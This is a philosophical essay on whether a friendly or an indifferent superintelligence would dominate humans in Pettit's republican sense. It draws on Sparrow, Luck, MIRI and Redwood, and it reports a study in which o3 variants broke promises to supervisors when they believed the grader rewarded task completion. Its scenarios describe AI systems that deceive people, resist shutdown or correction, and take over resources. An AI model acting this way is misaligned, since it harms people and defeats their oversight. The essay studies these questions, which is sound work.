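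Some people don't mind the prospect of being a superintelligence's pet. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said that people "want to be the family pet". The comparison with pets is slightly loose, because belonging to a kind owner isn't obviously bad for a dog, but it would be bad for an adult human, who can run her own life. A wife in a patriarchal marriage is a closer parallel, and Sparrow says that many women and employees will recognise the need to anticipate a powerful person's wishes.

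*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) draws a different lesson from how humans treat animals. It proposes a "Shepherd Test", which a superintelligence would pass only if it recognised the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans, for instance by manipulating their preferences, and refrained from it. A republican would welcome this restraint, but the superintelligence would still be in the position of an owner, held back only by scruples that humans had no means of enforcing.

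### Whether friendliness could remove the power

Suppose a friendly superintelligence runs every bridge in a farmer's district, repairs them promptly, and closes one only when that serves people's interests. It might seem not to dominate anyone under Pettit's 1997 definition, which concerns interference that ignores people's interests, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Interference that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could contest and resist it, and nothing forces this system to go on caring about them.

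The system might also ask people what they want and do it. Sparrow thinks this would still not be enough, because power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to check it if its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The system that runs the bridges listens, but no one can check it, and the farmer crosses because it continues to respect her wishes.

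This reply assumes that humans could not switch the system off, an assumption Sparrow takes from writers on superintelligence such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If humans could reliably switch it off, the second step of his argument would fail, although republicans would then want to know who held that power.

Finally, engineers might build the system so that it could never want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could do this with a superintelligence. He also warns that a machine with a fixed idea of human interests might keep it after people's ideas had changed. But he seems to accept that humans would keep their freedom if the machine *could not* act against their interests.

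Pettit leaves some room for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds that someone's character reduces domination only if it makes him unable to interfere, as a deep-seated neurosis might. An owner's firm principles are not enough. But Sparrow may concede too much. A machine that could never harm the farmer might still lock her bridge on race days to stop her gambling, though she never asked it to. On Pettit's later view, this would dominate her because she has no control over it. To avoid this, the wiring would have to prevent the machine from overriding people, even for their own good.

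Whether unfreedom under a superintelligence justifies halting research also depends on the benefits people would give up. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have reason to become an AI's pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular. Some might be, since a friendly superintelligence could perhaps cure blindness and hold back floods, removing many of the natural limits that republicans already want the state to relieve. People would then have far more options than before, but all of them would be subject to one agent's will. Pettit's priorities suggest that this is a bad trade-off in general, but they don't settle how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

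### Putting God in the machine's place

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, defends the bargain in some cases. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in terms of what people should want:

1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If so, they ought to want a world in which nothing dominates them.
3. Anyone who ought to want such a world ought to hope that it contains no friendly superintelligence.
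4. So people ought to hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

Luck thinks a good deal depends on whether this is right. People board planes because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and likely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could decide not to fly without knowing the odds. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence is bad, that may be enough to decide against building one.

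Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. To avoid disputes about scripture, he borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Such a being knows which action is best, and no irrational influence keeps him from doing it, so he is also perfectly good. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's points also applies to God.

| Sparrow on a friendly superintelligence | Luck's parallel |
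|---|---|
| Its benevolence does not stop it from being a dictator. | God's goodness gives humans no control over what he does. |
| Humans could not overthrow it. | Humans could not overthrow God either. |
| If it cannot want to harm people, it may not be a genuine agent. | God cannot want anything immoral, yet people usually regard him as an agent. |
| Humans could not look it in the eye as an equal. | Humans are even further from being God's equals. |

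So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble "pro-theists", who want God to exist whether or not they believe he does. They have to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first because he finds no relevant difference between God and the machine.

Swinburne's God is a useful comparison because he is good by definition and cannot become cruel, whereas Minsky's pets have to worry that their luck will run out. Someone who doesn't object to living under such a God may find that the machine bothered her because of its danger, as Goodin and Jackson would say, rather than its power.

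A republican can still accept the conclusion about God. It is not absurd to call a being a master if he can do as he pleases with people who cannot resist him, and many believers do call God their master. They may still want him to exist because they care more about justice or eternal life than about non-domination. But unlike God, a superintelligent machine is something people must decide whether to build, and its goodness would depend on engineering.

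Luck also cites a passage from *Republicanism* in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the regime he describes. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore differ from Sparrow's, though he admits that the phrase may be rhetorical. It probably is, since Pettit was doubting whether humans are good enough to run republican institutions, not recommending a ruler whom nobody could remove.

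### Domination for the right reasons

Luck's case against the first premise depends on two imagined futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, grows decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity in it.

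He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, or as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for someone to dominate them for the right reasons. The ideal dominator would interfere only when it was right to, and would count the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

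Only a check beyond human control would save the aliens, and such a check would dominate humans. A republican will first think of a law, since laws against murder don't dominate people who share control over them. Perhaps humans could instruct the machine in advance to prevent any such attack, much as the farmer arranges for the landowner to lock the bridge on race days. But the farmer can cancel her arrangement, and the decadent humans would certainly cancel theirs. Luck does seem to have found a case in which domination is better than the alternative.

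It is less clear how much this weakens Sparrow's argument, since he had already allowed that people might sometimes have reason to accept a master. They still disagree about the loss of freedom, which Sparrow considers a serious drawback of living under any superintelligence. Luck agrees that people would be less free, but says that the loss would not make developing the machine bad, provided that the machine was the right kind of dominator.

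Luck's other example is parenting. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents could avoid dominating their children only if the children gave up more important things, such as intimacy. She wants the least dominating arrangement that still gives children adequate care. Luck grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

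Parents are a poor model for a superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws that penalize abuse can reduce domination within families, but no court could remove humanity from a superintelligence's care. Children also grow up, while humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. Philosophers of religion disagree about whether the parental model suits even God. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, rejects Nicholas Hadsell's suggestion that God has authority over people because he is their parent, arguing that this misunderstands his relation to mature, rational creatures.

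In his conclusion, Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone, though developing one may well be very bad for other reasons.

### Checking the dominator's reasons

Someone would also have to find out whether the superintelligence was the right kind of agent. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a short reply to Luck, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't.

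Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a fuller argument about the second possibility, though without discussing Luck. He imagines a rather favourable arrangement in which a superintelligence tries to do its job, a constitution limits it to a domain such as checking compliance with treaties, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it. Rost still finds domination, because a formal right to override the system means little if humans cannot use it in practice. Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials, but these reforms do not remove power that comes from the gap in ability itself.

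Rost also argues that Pettit's idea of contesting power assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, because people have to be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Legislators may know less about money than a central bank does, but they can assess its performance and change its mandate. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow, and it might influence the measures people used to judge its record. Its subjects could not then tell whether it was dominating them for the right reasons or the wrong ones.

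Control doesn't always require understanding. A patient can refuse an operation that she doesn't understand, and a farmer can have a sluice shut without knowing any hydraulics. A working veto would give humans some control over a system far cleverer than they are, at least if the system did not deceive them about what they were vetoing. But such a veto is difficult to secure. A system that could resist correction might choose to accept it, but humans would then depend on its continuing to do so. Its design might instead make resistance impossible, but Rost says nobody has shown how to do that at that level of ability.

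Rost mentions that several superintelligences with different objectives might check one another. That could make each less dangerous, though humans would then depend on a balance of power among systems they did not control. He concludes that the problem calls for new normative theory. But the existing theory seems to imply clearly enough that such a system would dominate people, though it offers them no remedy except not to build it.

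### Letting people choose

Sparrow and Luck both assume that the superintelligence is an agent with a will. Sparrow writes of its whims and wants, and Luck extends his argument to any suitably intelligent agent, including a benevolent alien civilisation. Republicans need this assumption because, on their view, only agents can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weather dominates people only metaphorically.

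The assumption is easy to grant if the system is friendly. It then cares how people fare, so it has to form some view of what they want and decide whether to intervene when they choose badly. If it doesn't intervene, it is *letting* them choose. The farmer then has somebody to please, and it makes sense to say that she crosses the bridge with the system's permission.

Something can be powerful, beneficial and impossible to resist without being a master. Suppose that a valley has had gentle rain and mild winters for a thousand years. Its people depend on the weather at least as much as a dog depends on its owner, and they could do nothing if it changed. But they don't need the weather's permission to farm, and no republican would call them its pets.

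Republicans can often attribute the power of today's software to the will of whoever uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses in which algorithms assign work and cut the hours of people who fall behind, usually without a means of appeal. Even if the program has no will, the company that chose it does, and could presumably change the program. But nobody could overrule the superintelligence that Sparrow imagines, so if it had no will of its own, there might be no master.

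Sparrow says it is unclear whether a machine that could never want to harm people would still be an agent. If it would not, then on the republican view it could not dominate them, however tightly it limited their choices. Luck replies that a decent person cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet is still fully an agent. Luck seems right, at least about a machine that still decides for itself how best to help.

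## A superintelligence whose goals are indifferent to humans

Many people who worry about superintelligence expect a machine that doesn't care about humans at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence made with today's methods would probably use up the Earth in pursuit of some strange goal of its own. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's older summary that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else.

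Such a machine might not spare people, even though doing so would take very little of its power. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page in the book's online supplement, explains why. A human body needs about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for a machine that could capture most of the Sun's light. But the machine would set that power aside only if it preferred living humans, or something they led to, to everything else it could do with the power. Similarly, most people don't feed the nearest anthill, though it would take only a little sugar. The machine would also have to make some effort to leave the Earth alone. It would start here, where it could boil off the oceans as coolant, and its collectors around the Sun would darken the Earth unless it kept a gap in them that followed the planet round its orbit. Soares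 said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The question of freedom under such a machine arises only if some people survive, and there may be no survivors. The supplement says, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* holds instead that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill large fractions of people but probably not all of them.

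Survivors would also have some evidence that the machine was not indifferent after all. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it cares about humans slightly. Suppose also that it leaves some of them alive 60 per cent of the time if it cares and 3 per cent of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning goes:

- The probability that it cares and people survive is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.
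- The probability that it is indifferent and people survive is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285.

Survivors should then think it slightly more likely than not that the machine had some preference about them, though they began by thinking this very unlikely. They might not like this preference. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and another that lets them develop but steers them towards its own odd tastes. Republicans would readily call either machine a master. Survivors whom the machine doesn't care about at all are a harder case.

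### An agent without sympathies

Only an agent can dominate, so a superintelligence must be an agent to dominate humans. Pettit's 2026 paper counts a system as an agent insofar as it can reliably bring about some effect across certain variations in its environment, guided by its representations of that environment. The system needn't succeed every time, and the definition doesn't mention feelings.

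He then distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *plan-making* agent can pursue its goal in a relatively open range of circumstances because it works out what each one requires. A *plan-taking* agent has ready-made plans for a limited number of circumstances and recognises which one it is in. His example of a plan-maker is a local council that does whatever seems best to reduce dangers to the public. The lifesavers it hires are plan-takers, with one plan for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer carried out to sea by the current. An automatic sluice gate with three settings for three water levels might be a very simple plan-taker, while a superintelligence would be a plan-maker.

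MIRI's *The Problem* similarly says that a superintelligence can be goal-oriented without human-like desires or emotions. It need only persistently change the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome. *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program. If an opponent spoils one of its plans, Stockfish makes another, and it won't go easy on her out of fairness or mercy, whatever she does.

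An agent in this sense isn't necessarily a master. Wolves pursue prey reliably, guided by sight and smell, and a pack might keep a farmer off a hill path for years. Yet it seems wrong to say that the wolves dominate her. The likely reason is that Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power to interfere, and wolves presumably don't know that they are closing off one of her options. A system that planned better than humans in nearly every domain could hardly fail to know that it had such power. It would matter to Kolodny that the system isn't human, but not to Pettit, who already accepts that companies and states can dominate.

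### A reservoir, a guarded bridge and a bridge nobody bothers with

Suppose an indifferent superintelligence has built a computing plant in a farmer's valley, and no human can stop it from doing as it likes there. Here are three ways it might affect her:

- **The reservoir.** The machine needs coolant, so it dams the river, and the water covers both the bridge and the ford. Who used to cross there plays no part in its plans.
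- **The guarded bridge.** The plant's power cables lie on the far bank, and people might cross to cut them. The machine locks the bridge, confines anyone who looks likely to try, and tells the rest that the planks are rotten.
- **The ignored bridge.** The cables run elsewhere and the machine has enough water. It could close the bridge in seconds but would gain nothing by it, so the farmer goes to market as she always has.

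The table applies four tests to the farmer's freedom to cross: the neutral test, the intention test, the responsibility test and Pettit's test. Pettit's test is whether another agent has uncontrolled power over her choice.

| Situation | Neutral test | Intention test | Responsibility test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir | Unfree | Unable | Unfree if the machine or its developers can be responsible | Unfree if the machine knows it can open or close the crossing, otherwise non-free |
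| The guarded bridge | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree on the same condition | Unfree |
| The ignored bridge | Free | Free | Free | Unfree if the machine knows it could close the bridge |

The neutral column is easy to fill in, because water and locks are external obstacles and the ignored bridge has none. The intention test treats the guarded bridge as unfreedom because the machine keeps people away from the cables as a means of protecting its power supply, much as an empty road was the dictator's means to a quick journey. The reservoir blocks the farmer only as a side effect, since the machine's cooling would work just as well if the farmer rowed across.

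MIRI's account of obstacles might seem to count against calling even the guarded bridge a case of domination. MIRI writes that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, humans who get in the way count as obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle". Someone could infer that the machine has no will towards the farmer, just as a man with a wheelbarrow has none towards the wall he steers round.

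To deceive the farmer about the planks, the machine has to represent what she believes, which options she thinks she has, and which of them she would take if she believed something else. Even if the machine regards her as no more important than a wall, it has to treat her as someone who chooses, because a wall has no beliefs and can't be deceived.

Unlike a flood, the machine also stops the farmer with a probability that depends on what she intends to do. Suppose high water closes the bridge on one day in ten. Her chance of finding it closed is then 0.1 whether she means to go to market or to cut the cables. But the machine might stop her with probability 0 if she means to go to market and 0.9 if she means to cut the cables.

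Some natural obstacles also depend on her choices, since an unstable slope may slide only if she walks on it. But if she found a way round, the machine would move its guard, while the slope would stay where it is. The machine can therefore control an outcome as circumstances change, which Pettit's definition of an agent requires. So the guarded bridge looks like a clear case of domination.

### Having no wishes about what people do

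The other two situations are more difficult, and Pettit himself once wrote something that would put them on the side of nature. Note 35 of *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* says that people do not depend on another's will in the relevant sense if the other has no wishes about what they should do. The case for treating an indifferent superintelligence as a natural limit might then go like this:

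1. People are unfree only if they depend on another agent's will.
2. They don't depend on an agent's will in the relevant sense if it has no wishes about what they should do.
3. An indifferent superintelligence has no wishes about what people should do.
4. So it does not make people unfree, however much it limits their choices.

The third step does not distinguish the machine's final goals from its instrumental ones. Its final goals give no weight to human choices, but it may still want people to stay away from its cables because this helps it to compute. Similarly, a planter who cared only about sugar, and about his slaves only as a way of getting it, would have no ultimate wishes about how they lived but would still have definite wishes about what they did all day. Republicans have never held that a master must take an interest in his slaves for their own sake to dominate them.

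A machine with no concern for human welfare could therefore have detailed policies about human behaviour. It might limit how deep people dig their wells and how much electricity they use, and forbid anyone to study computing. People would have to consider every day what it would allow, though none of its rules would be meant to help or harm them.

That leaves the reservoir and the ignored bridge, where the machine seems to have no wishes about the farmer even along the way. Here note 35 does support the natural side, but read broadly it conflicts with the main argument of the paper it belongs to. Pettit argues there that nobody becomes free by winning a powerful person's favour. We can construct a parallel argument about escaping his notice:

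1. Suppose the farmer doesn't depend on the landowner's will as long as he has no wishes about what she does.
2. He has the key to the bridge and takes a close interest in where she goes. So she is unfree.
3. If he lost interest in her, she would be free, although he still had the key.
4. So she can make herself free by becoming too dull or too harmless to be worth his attention.
5. But nobody becomes free just by being beneath a powerful person's notice.
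6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Anyone who finds it absurd to gain freedom by flattery should probably find it absurd to gain freedom by keeping one's head down. People without power have often done this around people who have it, and it is a form of deference even if the powerful never see it.

The note is more plausible if read more narrowly, as requiring that an agent have no wishes about what people do and be unable to form any. A river meets this requirement, and so might an advanced machine that had modelled only protein folding and had no representation of people. Such a machine could flood the farmer's ford as innocently as a mill owner who had never heard of it. But a superintelligence that can plan in nearly every domain can plan about people, and it could form a wish about the farmer as soon as her behaviour affected its goal.

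The distinction between what is possible *for* an agent and what is merely possible gives the same result. To close the ignored bridge, the machine would need only a reason, like the landowner with the key in his pocket. It would not need new equipment, and no new agent would have to appear.

Someone who classes the machine as a natural limit can object that its goals are fixed, while the landowner could change his mind on a whim. This difference matters because the farmer might be able to work out which actions the machine would respond to and avoid them. But the machine's plans can change even when its goals do not. If it builds a new plant next year and lays the cables under the bridge, her walk to market suddenly becomes an action the machine would respond to, and she had no say in where the cables went.

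### Why the reservoir does not stay a natural hazard

In the reservoir case, the loss of the crossing is separate from the power behind it. Like the mill owner, the machine interferes with the farmer only if it knows what its water does to the crossing. Someone who prefers note 35 might object that even then it had no wish to stop her. But even if we grant this and treat the lost crossing as a natural limit, much like a flood, the machine could also take away her other choices, such as where to live and what to plant, if it had a reason. She therefore has those choices only at the machine's discretion.

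The situation is also likely to change if the farmers do anything about it. Suppose they build an embankment to save their ford, and it deprives the plant of a tenth of its coolant. Until then, their behaviour made no difference to the machine. A flood might overtop the embankment, but the machine, unlike a flood, now has a reason to break it and to stop the farmers from building another.

The same thing would happen with any defence that worked. People could shelter from the machine's side effects as they shelter from storms, but only while sheltering did not interfere with its goal. Once it did, the machine would treat them as an obstacle, as it treats people who threaten its cables. MIRI expects an AI of this kind to respond in the same way to attempts to shut it down or change its goals. On this view, the machine leaves people to themselves only within limits that it sets and could enforce.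 A river sets no such limits, so the comparison with nature fails when people's efforts to protect themselves interfere with the machine's goal.

There might be survivors to whom none of this applied. If the machine took what it wanted from the valley and left for another star, the farmer's river would be ruined, but she would not be subject to anyone's will. Her freedom would be limited only as an earthquake would limit it, provided she was fairly confident that the machine wasn't coming back.

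### What trained models do with beliefs about people's wishes

There is some early evidence on whether a real AI system would be as unaware of people as a flood is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports tests on versions of o3, an OpenAI language model, taken from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers trained these versions further on invented documents. Some came to believe that their grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others came to believe the reverse. Each was then given a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader wanted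 the task finished, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leaders regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, and broke its promise anyway. So a trained model can represent what people want and act against it, which makes it less likely that an indifferent superintelligence would fail to notice them. But the evidence is limited. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks, and the method works only if the model really absorbs the false beliefs and the extra training changes nothing else that matters. It also measures whose preferences a model follows in its own work, not whether it has any policy about what other people may do, and o3 is very far from being a superintelligence.

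### Whether something mechanical can have a will

In note 33 of his 2011 paper, Pettit says that we cannot treat something as an agent while seeing it as mechanically predetermined. This provides a different argument for classing the superintelligence's actions as natural limits. A superintelligence would run on ordinary hardware, and given the same inputs and the same random numbers, it would presumably do the same thing every time. Someone who saw the locking of the bridge as the last step in a very long calculation might feel no more subject to a will than if a clockwork gate had shut in front of her.

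But the note is about how people can regard a thing at a given moment, and it applies to landowners too. While tracing every cause of the landowner's decision to lock the bridge, a neuroscientist might stop thinking of him as someone making a decision, but the farmer would still need the landowner's permission to cross. If being predetermined showed that the machine had no will, it might also show that people have none, and then nobody could dominate anybody.

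The mechanical view of a superintelligence would be difficult to maintain in practice. As MIRI points out, developers write the learning algorithm, but the algorithm produces the network, so engineers can't say why a modern AI makes a given choice. This doesn't make the AI an agent, since nobody can forecast next month's weather in detail either. Agency seems to depend on which kind of prediction works. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose, because she knows its goal and how good it is at achieving it. Attributing a goal to the weather doesn't improve the forecast. With a superintelligence, attributing goals to it would probably be the only way to predict much at all, and people who did so would already be treating it as an agent.

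Note 33 fits simpler machines better. If a gate closes whenever the water reaches a certain mark, the farmer can read the mark and plan her day around it, and she has no reason to think about the gate in terms of goals. If someone can move the mark, that person has the power over her crossing.

### The people who built it

An indifferent superintelligence might be an agent without being a *moral* agent. Unlike Hindriks's Indifferent Dictator, it might be unable to take people's health seriously. It could predict exactly what a considerate ruler would do, and could give an eloquent justification if people demanded one, but it would give one only to further its goal. If it could not respond to moral reasons as reasons, it seems as pointless to hold it morally responsible as to hold a wolf responsible.

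The responsibility test can be met even if the machine itself isn't responsible. Hindriks requires only that some agent be responsible for the obstacle, and it need not be the agent that imposed it. The machine's developers are obvious candidates. MIRI complains that engineers have released increasingly capable systems year after year without understanding why those systems do what they do. If one of these systems later flooded the farmer's ford, its developers would resemble the man who locks a room without looking inside, except that they would have been warned.

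How much this shows depends on what the developers did. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might compare itself to Miller's caretaker, who searched the room before shutting the door. MIRI would answer that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, so the reasonable precaution is not to build one. Anyone who accepts this will hold the developers at fault, however carefully they tested the machine, and will consider the people it obstructs unfree.

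Respect is a less reliable guide here than it was with the dictator. A developer may have wanted only to cure blindness and made a terrible mistake. The farmer could demand a justification from that developer, but she could not accuse the developer, at least, of indifference.

For Pettit, whether someone is unfree depends on who holds power over her, and the people responsible for a power may not be the ones who hold it. Suppose a century has passed and the developers are all dead. The farmer's great-granddaughter still can't cross the river, and she can still truthfully say that reckless people caused this. On the responsibility test, that may be enough to make her unfree. On Pettit's view, dead people can't dominate her, so she is unfree only if the machine has a will of its own and she is subject to it. If it has none, she is non-free, like the children born on the island after their parents'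 captor had sailed away and died.

Developers have power while they are alive and have not yet released anything. If a company can decide more or less at will whether to switch on a machine that would take over everyone's river, people's choices already depend partly on what the company decides. It is not entirely clear that this counts as domination on Pettit's definition, since the company may know only that the machine *might* take over the river. But the farmer has much the same reason to want a check on the company as on the landowner. This complaint doesn't depend on whether the machine turns out to be an agent, and someone can still act on it before the machine is switched on.

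### What the verdict changes

Developers would be answerable for the harm whether the machine is classified as a master or as a hazard, and so would officials who had the authority to stop them and did nothing. Someone who blows up a dam is responsible for the flood, and someone who frees a murderer can't excuse himself by saying that the murderer had a will of his own. The classification matters more for how survivors regard the machine itself. If it can't respond to moral reasons, resenting it would be a little like resenting the sea, even on the view that it dominates them. Being dominated by something that can't be blamed is unfamiliar, because human masters have nearly always been people whom their subjects could also blame.

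It matters more for protection. Moving uphill and storing grain would help against the reservoir, but wouldn't stop the machine from closing other routes when it had a reason. A right to cross the bridge would help only if somebody could enforce it against the machine, and by assumption nobody could.

People might try to bargain with a superintelligence, which they can't do with a river. Despite its indifference, it would have a reason to keep an agreement as long as doing so served its goals better than breaking it. If it needed humans to maintain its power station, they would have something to offer, but it would then also have preferences about when they got up and whether they came to work. Once it no longer needed them, the bargain would give them little security, just as the planter's slaves would have little security after he bought a machine to cut the cane.

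Neither kind of protection looks promising once such a system exists, so anyone who wants to protect people's freedom has to do so mostly before it is built. Both classifications support this conclusion, but for different reasons. Someone who regards the machine as a hazard will ask how likely the disaster is and whether the benefits justify the risk. A republican will add that no company should be able to decide that for everyone else, even if its estimate of the risk is correct.

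How bad the loss is depends on which situation survivors are in, and republican theory ranks some of these situations in uncomfortable ways. Suppose one farmer keeps her bridge, and all her options, because the machine ignores it, while another loses her route to market when her bridge disappears under the reservoir of a machine that doesn't know people exist. If Pettit thinks an unused key is worse for freedom than a fair ban, he should also say that the first farmer suffers the graver offence against her freedom, because she, unlike the second, is in another agent's power. Most people would still rather have the bridge, and Pettit can agree, as he can about the flood and the landowner.

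The ignored farmer might even think herself better off than under a friendly superintelligence, since nobody supervises her, improves her character or locks the bridge on race days for her own good. Sparrow and Luck would both say that a friendly machine dominates people, and if the argument about escaping notice is right, a machine that ignores them does too. If the degree of domination depends on how easily a machine could bring itself to interfere, the indifferent machine dominates her more, although she may never notice it. A friendly machine would have to overcome its concern for her, whereas an indifferent one would close the bridge without hesitation as soon as the gain outweighed the electricity used.

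People living beside the reservoir, or under a sky that the machine's collectors had darkened, might not think first about their loss of freedom. They would be short of food and light, and would probably have buried most of the people they knew. Neither "unfree" nor "non-free" describes how badly off they would be, and a republican who called them non-free would not be playing down their suffering. The choice between the two terms depends on whether they were also in some agent's power, which they would need to know before deciding whether it was safe to build an embankment.
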